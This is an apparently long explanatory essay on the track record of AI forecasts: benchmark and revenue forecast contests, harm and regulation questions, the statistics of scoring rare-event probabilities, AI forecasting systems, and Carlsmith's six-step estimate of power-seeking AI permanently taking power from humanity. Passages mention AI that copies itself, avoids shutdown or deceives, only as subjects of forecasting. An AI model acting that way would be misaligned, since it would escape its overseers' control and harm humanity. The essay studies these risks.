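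Open Philanthropy (2023) checked for bias in the forecasts from a prize tournament it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Of the 111 questions, 69 had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts were neither too high nor too low overall and would have looked well calibrated to anyone who checked only the total.

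About 70% of these forecasts beat a uniform guess, but they scored much worse than Metaculus forecasts usually do on numerical questions. Questions due in two years were no harder than those due within one, and larger crowds did no better than smaller ones. The overestimates may matter less than they seem to, because some questions counted the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends on conference deadlines. The analysis covers a period that ended before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show whether forecasters have since learned from their mistakes.

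### The 2025 contest

At least one group does seem to have learned, or was better informed to begin with. For a survey that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, as AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were mostly followers of AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and unusually worried ones. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to replace all human workers would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

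| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

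Four forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly, and one was too high. Some participants also gave 80% intervals. About 81% of their 684 valid intervals on the five benchmarks contained the result, very close to the ideal 80%, but these intervals concern only five outcomes in one year. The FrontierMath forecast was also excellent partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final result and the median after it was about 10% above, so the errors offset each other in the overall median.

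The same people were much worse at forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the 80% intervals extended that high. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that with a better figure, people who expected revenue to triple would have forecast about $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

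Participants who expected AI to surpass human workers sooner were not significantly more or less accurate at forecasting benchmark scores. This makes it hard to settle the argument about long-term timelines by checking who forecast last year's scores better. A person can expect scores to rise quickly and still believe that systems with high scores are far from doing useful work.

Other forecasters overestimated progress that year. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, included a curve that put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes in August and that coding scores were also behind the scenario. METR's highest value was still below four hours in May 2026.

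### One forecaster's errors in two years

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, finished third among the 421 forecasters. Her 2025 forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark and far too low on revenue, which she put at $17 billion. In January 2026 she forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The best measured value was then just under five hours. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours, and she went slightly higher because progress seemed to be speeding up.

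By early March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she cites METR's time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and guesses that the true horizon at the end of the year will be over 100 hours. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone was weak evidence. But the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. Cotra had also listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do at the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four. One was writing a paper from scratch that was fit for a leading mathematics journal. That prediction was proved wrong in September by OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

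Lowering her next forecasts to correct for her 2025 results would have made her worst forecast even less accurate. The verdict on a forecast can also depend heavily on which measurement is used. The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would put that model below her range, above it, or far above it.

### Harm and regulation

Few forecasts of harm have been scored, and most of those concern a company's assessment of its own products. In the 2025 contest, participants predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median forecasts of a rise were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Treated as one person's forecasts, these medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. This doesn't show skill, though three related questions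 about a single company are very little evidence either way. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

On weapons, many participants argued that models wouldn't invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. Their error was to overlook the other way to meet OpenAI's criterion, which was for a model to give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

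Each edition of the annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions, some on policy, which its writers grade a year later. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. In a breakdown of the earlier predictions, with half credit for partial hits, they scored 67% on policy (six predictions), 67% on safety (three) and 38% on geopolitics (four). With so few predictions, the differences could easily be chance. The predictions also come without probabilities, so their calibration can't be checked. The writers found that they were wrong about timing more often than about direction. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but it took until about 2022.

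LEAP asks for probabilities of harm and regulation, but its questions are too recent to have been tested much. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the order didn't count because the models had already been released. The question remains open, even though a company might have asked it to find out whether governments might cut off its customers, which the order did.

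In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. This will be one of the first numerical forecasts of serious AI harm to reach its deadline.

### Whether to correct for the bias

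Forecasters have shown the clearest skill at predicting benchmark scores about a year ahead, at least among people who follow AI closely. On the same kind of question, broader panels and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast scores would rise, which is the clearest bias in the record. Whether to correct a new forecast for this bias depends on how strong the evidence for it is after allowing for correlation.

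Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the superforecasters' probabilities in the XPT were right or that outcomes like these really had a 50% chance each. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the second explanation by about 2,000 to 1. If they count as one event that the superforecasters put at 9.7%, they favour it by about 5 to 1, which leaves a 16% chance that the superforecasters' probabilities were right. That alone would be a weak basis for a correction, but Steinhardt's contests, the Metaculus tournament and both LEAP forecasts show errors in the same direction, and they cover several different years. Together, this evidence makes it reasonable to correct a broad panel's forecasts of benchmark results due within a year or two.

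It is better to correct the starting point than to multiply the final probability by some factor. For LEAP's time-horizon question, this would mean starting from the 5.6 hours that the recent trend implies, instead of 3.5, and asking the panel for reasons to go lower. There are good reasons to go lower. For instance, no score can exceed 100%, yet several people in the 2025 contest forecast RE-Bench scores above the theoretical maximum. The correction should also depend on who made the forecast. Participants in that contest already expected fast progress, so correcting their answers would have accounted for it twice. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes this year's contest, which also covers revenue and public opinion. Its results should show whether the participants' accuracy in 2025 was a fluke.

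Outside benchmarks, forecasters erred in both directions. Their forecasts were too high on climate technology, research papers and public concern about AI, and too low on AI companies' revenue. The sensible response is to widen the ranges without shifting the central estimates.

We can't infer from higher benchmark scores that AI's practical effects will come sooner by the same amount. Companies can train models directly on tasks that a computer can check, which helps explain why coding and mathematics scores keep beating expectations. Progress is less impressive on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated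 horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

Applying the correction to a probability of catastrophe would be a particularly bad mistake. The superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four events that all happened, but they were wrong about how quickly AI would learn to pass tests. That error doesn't justify making their probability of an AI disaster several times higher, because a disaster also depends on what people do with AI and on whether safeguards work. The record contains almost no resolved questions about either.

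## Whether forecasting skill can be shown for rare and distant events

Resolved questions about harm will slowly accumulate, but testing small probabilities takes a great many of them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of n similar, independent events a probability p, and none of them happens. If she was right, the chance of that result was (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. Observing n cases without an event therefore rejects, at the usual 95% level, only forecasts above about 3/n. Rejecting a forecast of 1% takes about 300 cases, or three centuries if each case is a year, and rejecting a forecast of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases.

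Forecasts that are too low can fail much faster. If someone says 1 in 10,000 and the event happens within the first 100 cases, she was either very unlucky or wrong. But until it happens, she looks like a better forecaster than someone who gave a higher, more accurate probability. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe every year. The first one takes 50 years to arrive on average, and until then people who say roughly 0% have better records than people who correctly say 2%. Under the Brier score, the 2% forecaster loses 0.0004 to a 0% forecaster in each quiet year and gains 0.0396 when the catastrophe comes, which makes up for 99 quiet years. She will probably come out ahead eventually, but there is a 60% chance that a 25-year contest would end without a catastrophe and the 0% forecaster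 would win.

These numbers assume independent cases. The formula that reduced the XPT's four AI questions to fewer than two also applies here. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 cases count as 300 / (1 + 299 × 0.1), or about 10 independent cases. Ten cases without an event reject only forecasts above 26%, and collecting more cases doesn't help, because at that correlation the equivalent number never exceeds ten. If 10,000 companies run the same AI model for a year without a disaster, and the main danger is a flaw that would affect all of them at once, their record is closer to one test than to 10,000.

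### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probabilities of events, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% even to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor say each forecaster must answer around a hundred million questions before there is a 95% chance that F has the better log score, and around a trillion for the Brier score.

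The numbers are so large because F's advantage is tiny. G's floor is ε = 1%, and only a fraction ε of the questions have a true probability p below it. On those questions, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)², which averages ε²/3. Over all questions, F's advantage is therefore ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. Under the log score it is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

Luck has a much larger effect, because even a perfect forecaster scores badly when an unlikely event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard error of √(0.1/N). For the standard error to be smaller than F's advantage, N has to grow as 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives the hundred million and the trillion questions respectively. A fuller calculation, with exact variances and constants, gives about 2 billion and 2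 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a systematic overestimate of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

### The same test with shared questions

Most of the difficulty in this set-up comes from F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical on every question with a true probability of 1% or more. Luck on those questions would cancel out, and only the questions below 1% would affect the difference between their scores.

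On such a question, F's log score beats G's by about 0.01 − p if the event doesn't occur and trails it by ln(0.01/p) if it does. Averaged over values of p between 0 and 1%, F gains 0.005 per question when the event doesn't occur and loses 0.0025 when it does, for an expected lead of 0.0025. The difference has a standard deviation of about 0.05 per question. After N questions, F's expected lead is 0.0025N, with a standard deviation of 0.05√N. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 times the standard deviation, which happens at about 1,100 questions.

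| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each, if F and G answer different ones | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Questions in total, if they answer the same ones | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Low-probability questions among these | 1,100 | 800 |

The figures in the last two rows are slightly optimistic because they are calculated as if the total were normally distributed. F has many small gains and a few large losses, so under the log score he needs closer to 1,400 low-probability questions.

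The more G exaggerates, the fewer questions it takes to show it. If she says 1% when the events really have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none of 300 will happen, and that result is 20 times as likely under F's forecasts as under G's. We can also test G's forecasts without comparing them with F's. By saying 1% on 1,100 questions, G predicts 11 events. If the true chance is 0.5%, five or six will happen on average, and if her forecasts were right, there would be only a 4% chance of five or fewer.

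So a forecaster's record can reveal exaggerated tail risks if someone scores the low-probability questions separately. But there are not a thousand questions comparable to extinction. A forecaster can be accurate on a thousand questions about whether particular banks will fail this year and still exaggerate the danger from AI. Questions about smaller AI accidents are more comparable, but many of them would depend on the same few models and companies. With a correlation of only 0.01 between each pair of answers, a list of any length provides no more evidence than 100 independent questions.

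Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes uncertain forecasters towards high numbers, because the log score penalizes near-zero forecasts so severely if the event happens. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a risk is 0.01% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5%. She gets the best expected score by stating the average, 0.51%, which is about 50 times her median. But that average is her probability for the event, and it is the number a decision-maker would want from her. However, nearly all of it comes from the 10% weight she gives to the bad case, and there is no track record against which to check that weight.

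### Extinction forecasts and short-range accuracy

Without a direct test, we would have to assume that skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to forecasting extinction. The tournament questions of Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had probabilities between 10% and 90%. In 2022 they acknowledged that nobody had tested whether their ways of selecting and training forecasters produce teams that can forecast tail risks.

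The XPT gave the first evidence on this, because its participants answered both short-range questions and questions about extinction. They gave these probabilities for human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and an expert at the upper quartile gave at least 100 times the probability of a superforecaster at the lower quartile. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks are all close to zero, and none is statistically significant. Accuracy on those questions therefore gives us no reason to prefer either end of the range.

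This means that nobody can yet use the short-range results to choose between 0.38% and 3%. Short-range skill could still be relevant to forecasting extinction, because accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, especially when predicting no change scored well on many of them, and noise hides correlations. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answer will be much better evidence of who understood the pace of AI than of who understood its danger.

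Other ways of picking good forecasters lead to conflicting answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that Metaculus and Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent short-range record, give higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. Sempere, who belongs to Samotsvety, warns that such subsets of good forecasters are tricky to interpret. XPT participants who rated the risk from AI higher also tended to rate the risks from engineered diseases and nuclear war higher. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from differences in how much people expect disaster in general.

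### Eight weeks of argument

When outcomes can't settle a disagreement between forecasters, argument may not settle it either. The XPT paid participants for persuading others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion. Participants who commented on the announcement partly blamed the format, which relied on comment threads and mostly anonymous usernames. About half of the experts also dropped out.

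*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes another attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute, in spring 2023, with 22 people and a better format. Eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. They estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

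The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% and 88%), but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

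Even reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the sceptics' view over the concerned group's. The sceptics gave this outcome a 99.88% chance and the concerned group gave it 80%, so it would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1. For the XPT's median risk estimates of 0.38% and 3%, the ratio would be 1.03 to 1. Reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would be even weaker evidence. Only a catastrophe would strongly favour one view over the other, and few people would survive to score the forecasts.

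### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Skill at forecasting extinction by 2100 is hard to show because the event is distant as well as rare. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence in past forecasts of ten years or more. He found it hard to learn much of value from them because many were too vague to judge and few stated a level of confidence.

A rare exception is a set of forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and could fully score only in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, analyse the results. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered a similar list and also forecast 40 possible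 border changes and secessions. These are their Brier scores, beside those for always stating the average rate:

| Horizon | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: average rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

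Every group's score worsens the further ahead it forecasts. This is partly because more borders change in 25 years than in five, and outcomes that are more evenly split are harder to forecast. A fairer test compares the forecasters' error with the error from always predicting the average rate, though nobody could have known that rate in advance. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third smaller at five and ten years, but only 12% smaller at 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error at 25 years was still half that of the average rate. On average, they gave a 72% probability to the candidates that became nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't.

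Forecasters evidently have some long-range skill, which is more than strict sceptics had allowed. But only three countries on the nuclear lists changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects on which between 5% and 25% of cases would change, and they admit that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history. The answer scale also had steps of ten percentage points, so forecasters had to give the same answer whether they thought a risk was 3% or one in a million, and 65% of all answers were zero.

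The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which has not happened since 1945. The specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years and the others gave it 18%, so the specialists scored better when it did not happen. They would have scored worse than the others if it had happened before 2007. A single 25-year period also cannot show what the true risk was. Even at 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no nuclear use in that time, and Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody can know whether the risk was that high or a billion times smaller. The two groups gave nearly identical forecasts for the next 50 and 100 years, so even someone who trusts the specialists' better record learns little from it about the more distant risk.

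### Predicting other forecasters

When outcomes are unavailable, an organiser can pay forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used. The hope is that a forecaster who expects her colleagues to work hard and get close to the truth will predict them best by looking for the truth herself. In tests on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

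Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this defence assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict their colleagues' answers. Both assumptions are plausible for COVID-19 policies, on which data kept arriving. For AI extinction, the first is doubtful, and the second has been false since the XPT published its results. A participant in a new tournament who privately puts the risk at 10%, but expects the group's median to be near the published one, maximises her reward by copying the published number. A narrower range of estimates in the next tournament may therefore reflect only that participants have read the same report.

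The forecasters who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of risk, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so if most of a group gives low estimates, those members can predict the group's views well without knowing any more about the danger.

### Better ways of asking for small probabilities

People's answers about very small risks depend heavily on the form of the question. In the public survey that accompanied the XPT, respondents gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 5%. When the researchers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", and gave examples of unlikely events, the answers were about a million times lower. A Forecasting Research Institute employee thought the tournament's participants would be much less affected, because the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters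 are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even if the effect on superforecasters were a thousand times weaker, it would still change their answers by a factor of a thousand.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend improving these forecasts by splitting the question in two. Forecasters first estimate the probability that the event will ever happen, then give the dates by which it is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened, assuming that it does. Someone who thinks there is a 4% chance that AI will ever cause human extinction, and a 25% chance that it happens by 2100 if it happens at all, has implied a 1% chance that it happens by 2100 without choosing that number from a scale. For very early dates, the method can produce probabilities arbitrarily close to zero.

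Such methods can remove distortions that come from the scale and let careful forecasters express the distinctions they make, but they can't show that those distinctions correspond to real differences in probability. Changing a forecast from "about 0%" to "0.04%" makes it more precise, yet rejecting 0.04% as too high would require about 7,500 independent cases in which the event never happened.

### Whether machine forecasters have caught up

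AI systems now answer ordinary forecasting questions about as well as the best human forecasters, and they can answer thousands of them cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuous test that includes questions about data series, such as prices and temperatures, and questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on the market questions.

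Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, working largely alone, and had barely updated them, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The systems also see each question's market price. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it may have done little more than copy them.

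*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked how much information forecasters add to the market price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price shown to the forecaster, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Without the price, the institute's own baseline models did little better than always forecasting 50%. About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, but this does not make ForecastBench a good test of small probabilities, because a forecaster can score well on these questions by repeating the price.

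Other evidence supports the claim of parity on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters at Metaculus with a team of the ten best automated ones. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead that could easily be due to chance. The forecaster Robert de Neufville changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), having written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

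None of this establishes skill on rare events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the open question is how AI systems' accuracy declines on less traditional questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload the same position hundreds of times and count how often each outcome follows, which is impossible with real events. With enough replays, they could in principle measure true probabilities of 1% or less and compare AI forecasts with them.

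Testing systems on collapses in the game Freeciv would provide enough cases to measure their skill, which real catastrophes can't. It would at least expose a system that can't tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance even in a simple world. Passing would show that a system can forecast collapse in Freeciv, but that skill may not carry over to AI risk, because the game's designers wrote its rules and didn't include an AI that might deceive the players.

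### One question put to 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The question set no deadline and took its wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| | Median | Middle 90% of answers | Standard deviation |
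|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 4.6 points |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% | 23 points |

Kauk considers the models' answers unlikely to be independent judgments, because the models learned from much of the same text, including published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Treating their errors as independent gives their average a standard error of 4.6/√241, or 0.3 points, which probably understates the uncertainty about the risk.

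We can think of each model's answer as the true probability plus an error shared by all models and an error of its own. Averaging many models' answers removes most of the individual errors but leaves the shared one. The spread of the answers measures only the individual errors, so it would be just as narrow if the true probability were 0.1% or 60%. Newer models agree with each other more closely than older ones do, which could mean that they understand the danger better or that their training has become more alike. More expensive models gave higher probabilities, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Giving more weight to the more capable models would again assume that capability on other tasks carries over to this one.

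Forecasters can agree closely without being calibrated, because agreement only means that their probabilities are close to one another. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and machine forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Within months, the proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis showed that the forecasters had made the same error.

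For AI extinction, we can at most check where the agreement comes from. Kauk suggests testing whether the models' answers stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If the answers then varied widely, the 10% would mostly have come from what people have written. If they stayed near 10%, the number would have some other source, but we would still have no outcomes to compare it with.

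## Building a probability from parts when no record exists

An event that has never happened may consist of steps that are easier to think about than the whole. To estimate its probability, a forecaster can list the steps that would lead to it, give each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. The arithmetic is sound for any event: P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). But the answer depends on the list of steps and the probabilities assigned to them, and for an AI catastrophe both come mostly from the forecaster's judgment.

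### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives the best-known estimate of this kind. Carlsmith estimates the probability that by 2070 AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity and so destroyed most of the value of its future. His argument concerns systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion.

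| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
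| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the steps. Small changes would have been enough, because raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46%, doubles the product. Few people could say whether they believe 40% or 46%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, he got totals of about 1% and 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, partly "depending on my mood".

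A product of many probabilities is sensitive to changes in its inputs. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, six at 70% give 12%, and six at 90% give 53%. Someone who now considers Carlsmith's first two steps certain would get 9.9% by multiplying his estimates for the other four, though he chose those numbers for systems that might have been decades away.

Open Philanthropy had 12 people review the report. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave step 3 a probability of 0.1%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. He has since explained part of his doubt in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The argument for catastrophe needs a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad concludes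 that none of the leading defences of this claim establishes a strong enough version. His estimate is therefore a judgment about a philosophical argument, and nobody yet has experience with such systems that could show whether 0.1% or 40% was closer.

### How multiplication goes wrong

A common mistake is to give each step the probability it would have on its own. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver had divided the campaign into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won, and Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low. A candidate who survives three stages has probably shown some strength that will help him in the fourth. Dividing the campaign into stages was still reasonable. titotal notes that anyone who ignored them would have overrated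 earlier outsiders, such as Herman Cain, who led for a while before his support collapsed.

Treating the steps to a catastrophe as independent can cause a large error. If advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of six steps has a 90% chance in the hard case and a 10% chance in the easy case, then each step has a 50% chance overall. Multiplying those six chances gives 1.6%. The correct answer is about 27%, because all six steps happen 53% of the time in the hard case and almost never in the easy case. A forecaster who took the earlier steps into account would give 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and about 90% for each of the rest, which multiply to the correct answer. Carlsmith asks for conditional probabilities of this kind, but he warns that people may find it hard to imagine how much the earlier steps would change their minds.

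People also avoid extreme probabilities. If six steps each have a 99% chance and a cautious forecaster never goes above 90%, she will calculate 53% instead of 94%. Every extra step lowers her total, even one that only adds detail. The same caution can make the product too high if a step is very unlikely. titotal imagines a man who knows little about supervolcanoes and so gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his answer would make the product of any chain that included it about 700 times too high.

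The total also leaves out any path to catastrophe that nobody listed. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and cause a catastrophe even though step 2 was false. Carlsmith therefore treats his total as a lower bound for catastrophes of this type, and would add a percentage point or two for the missing paths. Others would add far more. One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave step probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

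Nate Soares, the reviewer with the highest estimate, objected that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. If six things must all go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 47%. Either outcome tends to look unlikely when a forecaster divides it into necessary steps. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by rewriting his argument with three steps instead of six, and again in terms of avoiding catastrophe. He got about a 5% chance of catastrophe every time, but he had adjusted the numbers to be consistent, so the agreement is not an independent check. Giving each version to different people would be more informative.

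### Bates's argument about the average

Even a forecaster who avoids these errors will be unsure about each step. Alex Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) that this uncertainty makes a single overall figure misleading. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probabilities of six steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents AGI. Their average answers multiply to 18.7%, close to the 23.2% they gave when asked directly for the overall figure.

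Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each of the six steps separately, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. He summarised them with the geometric mean of the odds, an average that very small values pull down strongly, and got 1.6%. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

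The lopsidedness is real, because a single step at 1% keeps the whole product at or below 1% when no other step can exceed 100%. But this doesn't justify acting on 1.6%. Suppose a danger is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1% or 19.9%. The geometric mean of the odds is again about 1.6%, yet the event will happen in 10% of such cases. If the event would cause $100 million in damage and a $5 million precaution would prevent it, the precaution avoids $10 million in losses on average. Someone who used 1.6% would value the precaution at $1.6 million and turn it down. Decisions like this need the ordinary mean, which for Bates's simulated products was 9.65%, six times his headline figure.

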